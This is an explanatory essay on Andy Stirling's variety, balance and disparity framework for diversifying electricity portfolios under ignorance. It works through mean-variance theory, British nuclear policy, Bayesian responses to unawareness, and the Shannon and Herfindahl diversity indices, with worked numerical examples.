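# Stirling's variety, balance and disparity framework for choosing portfolios under ignorance

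## Portfolios, variance and the electricity debate behind the framework

Andy Stirling's framework is a method for deciding how widely to spread resources when nobody can list every possible outcome, let alone assign probabilities. Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, developed it for electricity supply, where governments and companies choose between gas, coal, nuclear and renewable plants that will run for decades. He measures the diversity of the mix by three properties: variety (the number of options), balance (how evenly resources are spread across them) and disparity (how different the options are from one another). Decision makers can then ask how much performance they would give up for a more diverse mix. Economists already had a well-developed theory of diversification when he began, and much of his argument is about where that theory fails.

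### Diversification with probabilities

An option is something a portfolio can put resources into, such as a generating technology. Its share is the fraction of the portfolio's resources it receives, so the shares add up to one. The standard way of choosing shares goes back to Markowitz (1952), who began *Portfolio Selection* by rejecting the rule that an investor should seek only the highest expected result. Under that rule, no mixture ever beats putting everything into the best option. Sensible investors diversify anyway, so Markowitz concluded that the rule left something out and added variance.

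This example uses invented figures for two power plants. A £100 investment in a gas plant earns £20 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. The same investment in a nuclear plant earns £18 or loses £2, also with equal chances. The expected result, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability, is £10 for gas and £8 for nuclear. Variance is the average squared distance from the expected result. Both plants' results are always £10 away from their expected result, so each has a variance of 100. Gas is the better option taken alone, and an investor who looked only at expected results would buy only gas.

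Covariance is a measure of how far two options' results move together. For each possible combination of results, multiply the gas plant's distance from its average by the nuclear plant's distance from its own, keeping the signs, and then take the average. If the two always have their good years together, the covariance is 100. If their good years are unrelated, it is 0. If one always thrives when the other suffers, it is −100. With shares p₁ and p₂, variances V₁ and V₂, and covariance C, the variance of the whole portfolio is

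V = p₁²V₁ + p₂²V₂ + 2p₁p₂C

If the portfolio is split evenly between the two plants and their good years are unrelated, its variance is 25 + 25 + 0 = 50, half that of either plant alone. The variance is lower because half the time one plant has a good year while the other has a bad one, and the portfolio then earns exactly its average of £9.

| Share in gas | Share in nuclear | Expected result (£) | Variance, covariance 100 | Variance, covariance 0 | Variance, covariance −100 |
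|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 9.50 | 100 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 8.50 | 100 | 62.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the covariance is 100, adding nuclear power lowers the expected result without reducing the variance. When it is 0, moving from all gas towards an even split lowers both the expected result and the variance, but moving past an even split lowers the expected result further and raises the variance. Mean-variance optimisation is the search for the portfolios worth considering, those with the lowest variance for a given expected result. The investor then picks among them according to taste.

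The number of holdings is a poor guide to how well diversified a portfolio is. Markowitz thought a portfolio of sixty different railway securities was less well diversified than one of the same size spread over railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing, because firms in the same industry tend to do badly at the same time.

In *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalised electricity markets*, Roques, Newbery and Nuttall (2006) applied the method to British gas, coal and nuclear plants, using prices from 2001 to 2005, and found that the results depended heavily on covariance. Electricity prices followed gas prices closely, so a gas plant's revenue tended to rise with its fuel bill and its profits stayed fairly steady. A company that cared only about its own profits had little reason to own anything else. When they instead assumed a long-term contract at a fixed electricity price,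 the best portfolios included coal or nuclear plants. They also doubted that the best portfolio for a company was the best for the country, because a jump in the price of imported gas could hurt the whole economy without rewarding the owner of a plant that uses another fuel.

Mean-variance analysis takes the means, variances and covariances as given. Markowitz split the choice of a portfolio into two stages, forming beliefs about future performance and then acting on them, and confined his paper to the second. For the first, he suggested starting from past figures and correcting them by judgement. That is reasonable for railway shares, which have long price records, but an unbuilt reactor design has no such record, and neither does a fuel market after an upheaval nobody has imagined. Stirling uses "ignorance" for the extreme case, in which people know neither the probabilities nor all the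 possible outcomes.

### "Diversity" in British electricity policy

The privatisation of British electricity prompted his argument. In December 1987, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, the energy minister Michael Spicer called nuclear power a "vital contribution to diversity" and promised that privatisation would not endanger it. To this end, the government obliged electricity distributors to contract for a minimum amount of non-fossil capacity. Cecil Parkinson, then Energy Secretary, explained in Hansard (1988) that this would let both nuclear and renewable sources help maintain a diversity of fuels.

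Preparing the industry for sale then exposed what nuclear power cost. In a November 1989 statement, reported in full in Hansard (1989), Parkinson's successor, John Wakeham, acknowledged that nuclear electricity was more expensive than electricity from fossil fuels. He withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale and kept them in a state-owned company. A levy would spread the extra cost over all electricity suppliers. He gave up on new stations beyond Sizewell B, then under construction, and promised a review of nuclear power's prospects in 1994. He justified carrying on with an expensive technology partly on environmental grounds, but he listed diversity of supply first and returned to it repeatedly.

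Stirling's first paper on the subject, *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment*, appeared in 1994, in time for that review. In it he observed that diversity had become the main argument for continued government intervention in the sector, yet the concept had "no formal analytical basis". Nobody had said why diversity was good, what needed diversifying, or how much performance was worth giving up for it. Any industry seeking a subsidy could make such a vague argument. He still thought diversification was a better response to uncertainty and ignorance than probabilistic methods, and he borrowed an index from information theory to measure diversity. He used the index to estimate what the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity, and then tried out a calculation that balanced diversity against financial performance.

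Even in 1998, the trade department still defined diversity loosely, as "avoiding excessive reliance on any single technology, fuel or other factor". *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation*, a working paper by Grubb, Butler and Sinden from the years after the 2003 Energy White Paper, reports this definition, which depends on what counts as "excessive". Stirling later identified a further confusion, which was to treat diversity as a property of one part of a system when it belongs to the whole. Adding nuclear power to a mix of coal and gas makes the mix more diverse, but adding a reactor to a system that already runs mostly on reactors makes it less so.

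The review went against the nuclear industry. Michael Heseltine, the trade and industry secretary, told the Commons in May 1995 that there was no case for distorting the market in favour of one form of generation. He also predicted that an early end to nuclear power's part of the levy would cut electricity prices in England and Wales by up to 8 per cent (Hansard, 1995). Earl Ferrers told the Lords that independent consultants had concluded that the diversity of the fuel mix was unlikely to fall below its 1980s level before 2010 (Hansard, 7 June 1995). Later that month, he said in a written answer in Hansard that the review had found no compelling reason to doubt that the market would provide "an appropriate level of diversity" by itself. The government still valued diversity, but in these answers it used the 1980s level as a benchmark without explaining why that level was right, and opponents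 of a subsidy needed a measure of diversity just as much as its supporters did.

### From the first index to the general framework

The 1994 index captured variety and balance, and Rachel Western published a reply to it in January 1995. Stirling added disparity in a long 1998 working paper, *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, which combined all three properties in one index and tried it on a hypothetical British electricity mix. *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) put the formula in general terms, as the sum over every pair of options of their disparity multiplied by their two shares. For the first empirical application, *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan*, Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki (2009) interviewed nine energy experts in the two countries. *Multicriteria diversity analysis* (Stirling, 2010) presented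 the whole procedure as a way of appraising energy portfolios.

Stirling's view of what a diversity score means seems to have changed over time. According to Grubb and colleagues, his 1994 argument treated diversity as an inherent, value-free property of a system. By 2007 he wrote that an option's performance and its contribution to diversity are both subjective judgements, on which people can be expected to disagree.

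### The benefits he claims and the costs he concedes

Stirling claims four benefits for diversity, and the 1998 paper makes the fullest case for them. The hedge against ignorance is the one closest to the electricity debate. Nobody can describe every way the next forty years might go, but an engineer can describe how a gas turbine differs from a wind farm, so Stirling proposes to work from the differences between options. If two options depend on different fuels, supply routes and skills, an unforeseen event that cripples one has a fair chance of sparing the other. British experience lends this some support. Grubb and colleagues point out that the major interruptions of the preceding three decades came from miners' strikes, domestic fuel blockades and occasional power cuts, although public debate dwelt on imported fuel. Surprises can also be welcome. Bell Labs hesitated to patent the laser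 because it could see so few uses for it. Stirling adds that diversity is worth less to people when they are more confident in their appraisals of the individual options.

Diversity may also reduce lock-in, the tendency of a market to settle on one technology and stay there. Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, because producers learn, costs fall and complementary equipment appears. A technology that gains an early lead can therefore shut out one that would have been better in the long run. Stirling mentions the light-water nuclear reactor and the QWERTY keyboard as possible examples. These cases are contested, and he grants that conclusive evidence is hard to obtain, since it would require knowing how the abandoned technology would have turned out. The possibility of lock-in may be enough for the policy argument, because supporting several options leaves alternatives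 if the leading one disappoints.

The evidence that diversity promotes innovation is weaker. Stirling cites findings that industries with more variety progress faster and that cities with a wider spread of industries grow faster. But a thriving city also attracts new industries, so the causation could easily run the other way, and he himself calls the evolutionary metaphor behind much of this literature "somewhat tautologous". Research on regional economies in northern Italy and eastern Europe also suggested to him that too much diversity can keep good ideas from displacing bad ones, and that the best arrangement may be several different groups with loose links between them.

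The remaining benefit Stirling claims for diversity is that it accommodates people with different values. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining individual rankings into one social ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Stirling infers that no option can be objectively best for a society whose members disagree, and suggests a portfolio that includes something people of each viewpoint favour. This can work as a political compromise, but it does not avoid Arrow's theorem, because people also rank portfolios differently. Someone who thinks nuclear power is unacceptable at any scale gains little from a mix that limits it to a fifth.

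Stirling thinks diversity also has drawbacks that are close to unavoidable. Deliberate diversification puts resources into options that would otherwise have lost on merit, so average performance falls. In the example above, an even split lowers the expected result from £10 to £9. The 2007 paper adds transaction costs, weaker accountability and the loss of standardisation and economies of scale. The 1998 paper gives the example of nuclear reactors, which the United States built to many designs and France to a standard one. In retrospect, the American variety looks like a mistake. Some of the drawbacks can also be useful, since a little friction in a market can slow the rush towards a single technology. Even so, Stirling never recommends as much diversity as possible, and instead wants a way to work out how much is worth the drawbacks.

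Research funders face the same decision. Stirling quotes the economist Nathan Rosenberg's advice that governments should hold a deliberately diversified research portfolio, so that if any one major effort fails, there are others to turn to. Funders of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them, face this decision too. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) lists branches of the field that include teaching models human-aligned objectives and keeping systems aligned when people cannot practically evaluate their work directly. A research bet is a line of research that someone funds or staffs in the hope that its central assumptions are true. A laboratory that staffs the second of those branches is betting that oversight can still work when people cannot check the answers themselves.

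## Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Stirling begins his case for diversification by classifying what decision makers do not know. He asks whether there is a credible basis for probabilities and whether the possible outcomes are well defined. The answers give four states, and he assigns a method to each.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk: probability calculations | "Fuzziness" in 1998: fuzzy logic. Later "ambiguity": methods that compare different framings |
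| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: scenario analysis | Ignorance: diversity |

Probability calculations work best under risk. Stirling's examples in *Keep it complex* (2010), a commentary in *Nature*, include airline safety and the epidemiology of familiar diseases. In such cases people largely agree on what to count and have long records of it.

Under uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot credibly say how likely each one is. For example, the price of gas thirty years from now must fall somewhere on a single scale, but past prices are a poor guide to where. The distinction between risk and uncertainty comes from the economist Frank Knight, who argued in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that measurable uncertainty is so unlike the unmeasurable kind that it hardly counts as uncertainty. Under uncertainty, Stirling recommends scenario analysis, in which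 planners describe several futures and work out how each option would do in them, without saying how likely those futures are. The term "deep uncertainty" covers any situation without credible probabilities, so it includes both uncertainty and ignorance.

Knight's distinction addresses only the first of the two questions. Stirling lists Knight's book among the works that neglect ignorance, and much of his own argument depends on the second question.

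### From fuzziness to ambiguity

Stirling changed his mind about the third state. In 1998 he called it "fuzziness", meaning that outcomes lack sharp boundaries. For example, a wind farm may partly spoil a view, and fuzzy logic can express this by placing the view in the category "spoiled" to degree 0.7. Stirling justified putting this state beside risk on the grounds that degrees of membership, like probabilities, are weights that can add up to one. The analogy is weak, because a 0.7 probability that a view will be spoiled is about a future event, while a 0.7 degree of spoiling is about how well the word fits a view that people can already see.

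By 2010 Stirling had replaced fuzziness with ambiguity, in which experts disagree over how to frame the options or outcomes, or over what counts as a benefit or harm. In *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012), he points out that ambiguity can persist after the outcomes have occurred. People who agree about where genetically modified crops grow and what they yield may still disagree about whether the crops have done harm, because one person is thinking of human health and another of who controls the seed.

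Stirling's preferred method here is multicriteria mapping. Participants score and weight the options by their own criteria, and the analyst shows how the rankings depend on those choices. He and his colleagues used it in 1999 to study science advisers' views of genetically modified crops. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use" in policy-making, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, liked having the alternatives laid out.

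The 2012 paper also makes clear that the four states describe how people regard their knowledge. An engineer who trusts the failure records of existing reactors may treat a new one as a case of risk, while a critic who doubts that the records apply may see ignorance. The scheme alone therefore cannot settle whether a planner should use probabilities, because someone first has to argue for which state applies to the decision.

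### Surprises that nobody listed

Stirling supports his claims about ignorance with a long list of technologies that had unforeseen consequences. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in aerosol cans, seemed inert and harmless, and early risk assessments did not include damage to the ozone layer. Asbestos was an effective insulator that turned out to be dangerous. Other surprises, like the many uses of the laser, were pleasant. Telegraph companies in the 1870s resisted pursuing telephone patents, and Marconi at first thought of radio as a way to send messages between two points rather than to broadcast.

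Stirling argues that new knowledge can increase this kind of ignorance instead of reducing it. CFCs suggest how this can happen. People learned to make them and released them in large quantities, which created an ozone problem that nobody yet knew about.

Some of these cases are better evidence for diversification than others. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling says that dissenting voices gave early warnings about the ozone layer when formal assessments did not treat the damage as a possible risk. *Towards innovation democracy?* (Stirling, 2014) includes asbestos and CFCs among the cases in which delayed recognition of harm damaged health or the environment and cost firms money. Once somebody suspects a harm, listening to more people may help as much as holding alternatives, so the argument for diversification is stronger before anyone suspects it.

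### Ruling out the alternatives

The 1998 paper argues for diversification partly by ruling out alternatives, starting with probabilities understood as frequencies. A frequency is the proportion of comparable trials in which something happens. Many important decisions have no comparable trials because they are unique or irreversible or because conditions are changing fast. Britain, for example, could not privatise its electricity industry repeatedly to see how often each result occurred. Options also differ in cost, safety, pollution and other respects that do not reduce to one scale. Stirling accepts that investors are often thought to escape these difficulties because they have short time horizons and care mainly about money.

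Stirling supports this with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's statement that "probability does not exist". The quotation is awkward support, because de Finetti meant that probabilities exist only as people's degrees of belief, and he thought these were enough to reason with.

Stirling objects to using degrees of belief because the results depend too much on small differences in framing. In the earlier example of two power plants, the gas plant earned £20 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, while the nuclear plant had an expected result of £8. If one expert puts the chance of a good year for gas at 45 per cent and another at 35 per cent, the gas plant's expected result is £9 for the first and £7 for the second. The first expert therefore favours gas and the second favours nuclear, and neither has the records to prove the other wrong.

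*Keep it complex* offers some evidence that real disagreements are much larger. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave no uncertainty range, or a tiny one. The studies' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and a government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. This is good evidence that experts are overconfident, but weaker evidence against degrees of belief in particular, because analysts who disagree about which harms to include will get different answers whether or not they use probabilities.

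A planner who gives up on probabilities can still use rules that depend only on outcomes. Maximin, for instance, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, the gas plant earns nothing and the nuclear plant loses £2, so maximin picks gas. But suppose the planner has overlooked a war that would close the gas pipeline, costing the gas plant £30 and leaving the nuclear plant's results unchanged. If the planner had included the war, maximin would have picked nuclear. Similar rules, such as picking the option with the best possible outcome, also need a complete list of outcomes, which people lack under ignorance.

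Stirling rejects scenario analysis under ignorance for the same reason, perhaps too quickly. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) interprets scenario planning as an attempt to cover the whole range of possibilities without describing each one. For future greenhouse gas emissions, planners might combine extreme rates of population growth with extreme rates of technological change. Many surprises will then fall within a scenario they have already considered. An entirely new kind of event may still fall outside every scenario, so the method only reduces ignorance.

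Elimination leaves diversification as one of several ways to prepare for surprises. Stirling also mentions flexibility and redundancy, among others. For flexibility, an electricity company might build small plants that it could cheaply abandon. For redundancy, it might keep a spare plant of the same design. Stirling puts diversification first, noting that it is the only one of these strategies with its own proverb, about eggs and baskets. His better argument is that options are easier to describe than futures, so he shifts attention from the problem to the options.

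### The Bayesian reply

Stirling wrote in 1998 that Bayesians could at least debate whether probabilities apply under uncertainty, but that probabilities clearly do not apply under ignorance. Bayesians have a strong reply. They work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1, and a person can have a credence about an event that will happen only once.

One argument that credences should obey the rules of probability assumes that a person with a credence of 0.6 in a claim would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true. Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.6 that gas will be more expensive in ten years and a credence of 0.6 that it will not. She will pay 60p for a bet on each, spending £1.20 in total. Only one of the bets can win, so she will get back £1 and lose 20p whatever happens. If her two credences had added up to one, the bets would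 have cost £1 in total and she would have lost nothing.

Bayesians can also argue from choices. Steele and Stefánsson describe theorems showing that anyone who ranks a rich enough set of options consistently can be represented as having credences and maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are. A planner who says she has no probabilities therefore still acts as if she had some, if she chooses consistently enough. On this view, she would do better to state them so that others can criticise them.

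The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Dominic Roser's more practical argument that people almost always have some probabilities and should use weak ones if those are the best available. Roser does not think this rules out precaution.

Bayesians can account for ignorance by adding "something not on this list" to their list of possibilities. Philosophers call this item a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people reason this way every day. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without specifically considering a flock of swooping magpies.

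Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on anything like the scale needed to combat climate change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a policy maker thinks deployment is better than abstaining in every case she can describe. She values it at 10 on average across those cases, and values abstaining at 0 whatever happens. She gives a credence of 0.9 to the cases she can describe and 0.1 to the catch-all. If something unlisted happens, she expects deployment to be worth −200. The expected utility of deployment is then

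0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11

She should abstain, even though deployment is better in every case she can describe. Her −200 need not be arbitrary, because she can base it on how badly earlier technologies surprised people. Expected utility theory can therefore justify caution about the unknown, which is much of what Stirling wanted from an alternative to it. Karni and Vierø (2016) have developed a formal theory along these lines, in which people have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences, and assign a utility to consequences they cannot imagine and that may not exist.

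Stirling has since conceded part of the point. In the 2012 paper he accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, and objects only that these "cannot yield a single objectively aggregate value". A Bayesian who thinks probabilities are degrees of belief can agree with that.

### Adding to the list of possibilities

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones share the credence. Discovering a possibility that nobody had considered lengthens the list, but the standard theory takes the list as given and has no obvious way to extend it. Economists and philosophers study this problem under the name "unawareness".

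Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people saw imported coal as a viable alternative. Scientists had already discovered that human activity could change the climate, but this played no part in the decision. The planners arguably chose correctly without knowing one of the best reasons for their choice.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models such discoveries by building the list of possible states from acts and consequences. Each state assigns one consequence to every available act, so two acts and two consequences give four possible states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, and discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. Columbus discovered a new consequence, because he could not have included an unknown continent among the possible results of sailing west to India. The nuclear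 chain reaction was a new act, because people already knew about electricity and explosions but not about this way of producing them.

Karni and Vierø propose a rule for revising credences, which they call reverse Bayesianism. When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, she lowers her credences in the old ones by the same proportion to make room for it. Suppose a planner has a credence of 0.6 that gas will stay cheap and 0.4 that it will become expensive. She then realises that a government might ban gas, and gives that a credence of 0.2. Under the rule, her other credences fall to 0.48 and 0.32, which keeps them in the ratio of three to two. The rule does not determine how much credence she should give the ban.

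Steele and Stefánsson show that this cannot be a general rule. Suppose someone wonders whether their partner and a friend are having an affair or are just warm friends. It then occurs to them that the two may be meeting to organise a surprise party. That possibility favours warm friendship over an affair, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses should change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for which old beliefs to hold fixed when people become aware of something new. The ratio stays the same when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison, but a person may not know in advance whether it will be.

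Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that no plausible restriction on reverse Bayesianism gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to her cases by separating two steps, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to the new ones.

The catch-all is controversial too. If it covers every possibility a person has missed, she needs some idea of the complete set of possibilities to say what is left over, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone has this. They keep a more modest version, which covers only what she suspects she has missed. This version doesn't help people who don't suspect that anything is missing. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks that the case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism handles new possibilities well.

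Steele and Stefánsson argue that a person who expects her awareness to grow should already hold the credence she expects, on average, to have afterwards. This applies if she can say what her future credences might be and expects to go on reasoning well. She therefore cannot reasonably be confident today while expecting surprises to make her less so. For example, if a planner thinks future discoveries are equally likely to leave her with a credence of 0.3 or 0.5 that a new reactor will succeed, her credence now should be 0.4.

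### What is left of Stirling's argument

Stirling's claim that probabilities are inapplicable under ignorance is too strong. Someone who suspects that her list of possible outcomes is incomplete can still assign a credence and a value to whatever it omits, and she can be cautious without abandoning expected utility.

But coherence does not determine which numbers the policy maker should use. In the geoengineering example, she should abstain if she sets the utility of deployment below −90 for the case where something unlisted happens, and deploy if she sets it above −90. With −80 in place of −200, the expected utility of deployment is +1. A history of nasty surprises may justify a negative number, but it is hardly enough to choose between −80 and −100. Stirling's worry about sensitivity is strongest here, because two equally coherent people could reach opposite decisions with very little evidence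 to settle the matter.

The worry also applies to Stirling's own method. A decision maker must choose a diversity weight, which sets how much performance she will give up for more diversity, and that weight is also hard to justify from evidence. Replacing a credence with a diversity weight still requires a judgement. In both cases, the sensible response is to show how the answer changes over a range of reasonable values. Stirling recommends something similar in *Keep it complex*, where he asks experts to present alternative conclusions with the assumptions behind them, and Bayesians can do this too.

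Stirling's shift of attention from the problem to the options is easier to defend, and Bayesians have good reason to adopt it. A planner choosing a portfolio needs to judge how gas and nuclear plants would each perform if something unlisted happened, and whether both would do badly together. A catch-all category for unlisted events lets her record that judgement but doesn't help her make it. The differences between the plants are some of her best evidence about whether one unforeseen event would stop both, although using them this way may introduce hidden assumptions about joint failure.

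The lack of a general rule for revising credences is another reason to hold several options. If a discovery can change the relative likelihood of possibilities people had already considered, the portfolio that was best under the old credences may be a poor one afterwards. A country that still knows how to build and run more than one kind of plant can then switch more easily. Bayesians can include that flexibility in their calculations, but they have to estimate how often such discoveries will happen and how much they will matter. These considerations don't determine how many options to hold, or in what proportions.

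## Variety and balance in the first version of the method

In the first version of the method, from 1994, a decision maker scores each option's performance and chooses a weight for diversity. The method then determines how many options to hold and in what proportions. Stirling calculated diversity from the options' shares alone.

### Three ways to measure diversity from shares

The simplest measure is variety, the number of options. Stirling objects that it cannot distinguish a market split evenly between four options from one in which a single option has 99 per cent and the other three share the last 1 per cent. To do so, an index must also account for balance, and two such indices are in common use.

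The Shannon index is

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is an option's share, ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up over all the options. It comes from information theory, where it measures how uncertain someone is about the next symbol in a message. For electricity, imagine picking a unit of power at random and guessing which option generated it. With only one option there is nothing to guess, and H is 0. With n equal options H is ln n, which is 0.69 for two, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. As a rule of thumb, Grubb and colleagues take a value below 1 to mean that a system depends on one or two sources, and a value above 2 to mean that it has many sources and none dominates.

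The other index is the sum of the squared shares, Σp². Ecologists call it the Simpson index and economists call it the Herfindahl index. It is the probability that two units of power picked at random came from the same option, so a lower value means more diversity. It is 1 for a single option and 1/n for n options with equal shares. Economists often write the shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000.

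These indices can disagree, as three invented systems show.

| System | Shares | Number of options | Shannon | Herfindahl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three options at 33.3% | 3 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| B | One at 60%, four at 10% | 5 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| C | One at 90%, five at 2% | 6 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

C has the most options, B has the highest Shannon index and A has the lowest Herfindahl index, so each is the most diverse by one measure. The measures disagree because they give different weight to small options. In the option count, an option with a 2 per cent share counts the same as one with 90 per cent. The 2 per cent option adds 0.08 to the Shannon index and only 0.0004 to the Herfindahl index.

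The ecologist Hill made this weighting explicit in 1973 with a family of indices, which Stirling uses to compare the others:

(Σ pᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

Small options matter less as a increases. Setting a to 0 gives the option count, and setting it to 2 gives 1 divided by the Herfindahl index. As a approaches 1, the formula approaches e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the Shannon index H, which ranks systems in the same order as H. Anyone who uses the Shannon or Herfindahl index has therefore chosen a value of a, usually without saying so, and with it a view of how much variety matters relative to balance.

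Stirling preferred the Shannon index, partly because changing the base of its logarithm never changes the order of the systems, whereas cubing the shares instead of squaring them can. The comparison is unfair because changing the base only changes the units, like converting pounds into pence. The proper counterpart to changing the exponent is changing a, and moving a away from 1 can also reorder systems, as A and B show.

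His better reason is that the Shannon index is additive when an analyst subdivides the options. If half of a system is coal and half is gas, H is 0.69. If half of each is old plant and half is new, H for the four quarters is 1.39, which is 0.69 for the fuels plus 0.69 for the ages. More generally, subdividing an option raises H by that option's share multiplied by the Shannon index of the subdivision. The Herfindahl index is not additive in this way.

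Even so, Stirling thought the right index could vary from case to case, and he was wary of the prestige of Shannon's index. He repeated a story that the mathematician John von Neumann advised Shannon to call it "entropy", because most people do not know what entropy is and Shannon would win every argument by using the word.

### The exponential share rule

Let r be an option's performance score, with higher scores better, and let δ be the diversity weight. The method looks for the shares that maximise average performance plus weighted diversity:

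Σ rp + δH

If moving a sliver of share from one option to another would increase this total, the portfolio is not yet the best one. In the best portfolio, an extra sliver must therefore be worth the same whichever option receives it. Per unit of share, giving it to an option with score r and share p adds

r − δ ln p − δ

The first term is the option's performance. The other two are its effect on diversity, which is greater when the option's share is small. Setting the expression equal for two options gives

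r₁ − δ ln p₁ = r₂ − δ ln p₂

and rearranging gives

p₁/p₂ = exp((r₁ − r₂)/δ)

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Each share is therefore proportional to exp(r/δ). Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/δ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/δ)

If three options score 3, 2 and 1 and δ is 1, their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72. These add up to 30.19, so the shares are 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

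| Diversity weight δ | Share of option scoring 3 | Share of option scoring 2 | Share of option scoring 1 | Average performance | Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 2.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.58 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.13 | 1.09 |

With a larger δ, the shares move towards an even split, for which the average performance is 2 and the Shannon index is 1.10.

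The weight δ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the scores. If the decision maker had scored the same options 30, 20 and 10, she would need a δ of 10 to get shares of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the scores are in pounds per megawatt-hour, δ is how many pounds per megawatt-hour she would give up to raise the Shannon index by one.

The rule never excludes an option, however badly it performs, because the gain in diversity from adding a small enough share of it outweighs any fixed penalty. A fourth option scoring −4 would still receive 0.06 per cent of the portfolio when δ is 1. On a system of about 60 gigawatts, roughly the size of Britain's when Grubb and colleagues were writing, that is 36 megawatts, which is far less than one large reactor, so a planner would have to round the share down to zero.

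The rule can also be used to infer δ from a government's choices. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government keeps 40 per cent gas and 20 per cent nuclear power although nuclear power costs £10 more per megawatt-hour. If it thinks those shares are best, its δ must be 10/ln 2, or about £14. Any such estimate, including the one Stirling made in 1994, assumes that the government paid the extra cost for the sake of diversity. To the extent that Wakeham's real reasons were environmental, Stirling's estimate would be too high.

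### Applying the index to British electricity

The plain rule gives each option a fixed score, as if the hundredth wind farm were as good as the first. In his 1994 analysis of British electricity supply, Stirling allowed for renewable power becoming more expensive as developers use up the best sites. He compared the options only on financial performance, which had the best data.

He also had to decide how finely to divide the options. Since the analysis might find that more renewable power would add diversity, he chose categories that worked against that finding, dividing non-renewable sources at least as finely as renewable ones. He later described his conclusions about the government's interventions as "circumscribed, but quite robust". This precaution is a sensible way to test one claim, but it does not help a planner who wants to know the best mix and has no particular claim to test.

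The government soon took up the index. Stirling lists the trade department among its users by 1995, and Grubb and colleagues report that a technical paper for the 2003 Energy White Paper used a diversity index to show that British electricity had become more diverse over recent decades. The index also became a regular official statistic. According to the UK government's *UKESI data sources*, one of its energy sector indicators was the Shannon index for primary fuels, a category wider than electricity that includes, for example, the oil that goes into petrol. *UKESI 2015* (2015) also compared the G8 countries in this way. The government then discontinued the annual publication and planned to cover energy diversity in a quarterly bulletin instead, according to its *UK energy sector indicators* page. It could publish these statistics without choosing a diversity weight, so they did not settle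 how much diversity is worth paying for.

### Low-carbon scenarios

In the Cambridge study, published in a journal in 2006, Grubb and colleagues, including Paul Twomey, used both indices to test whether cutting carbon emissions would make British electricity less diverse. They relied mainly on three scenarios from the modelling for the 2003 White Paper. One continued existing trends, another assumed strong environmental concern, and the third assumed consumerist values and faster economic growth. The model gave a fuel mix every ten years from 2000 to 2050, with and without limits on emissions.

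Without a limit on carbon emissions, diversity fell in all three scenarios as gas came to dominate. With a 60 per cent cut in emissions from 2000 levels, it rose substantially in all three. A 45 per cent cut led to almost the same diversity in 2050, because the deeper cut came from adding carbon capture to gas plants, which still need gas. The rise was uneven, and in the existing-trends scenario with a 45 per cent cut, diversity fell between 2020 and 2030, when gas replaced coal and nuclear power before new renewable sources were ready.

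Grubb and colleagues think that systems with a lot of renewable power tend to be diverse because each renewable source has a limited number of good sites, and extra wind power becomes less valuable when the system already has a lot of it, so planners turn to other sources.

The study also examined scenarios from two research organisations, where the choice of categories makes a large difference. The Tyndall Centre's four scenarios for 2050, all with a 60 per cent cut, have Shannon indices between 1.63 and 1.91, compared with 0.75 for the 1998 mix. But the 1998 figure treats all fossil fuels as a single source. If they supplied about 70 per cent of electricity, split equally between coal and gas, counting the two separately would add 0.7 × 0.69, raising the 1998 index to about 1.23. The low-carbon scenarios would still be more diverse, but by much less.

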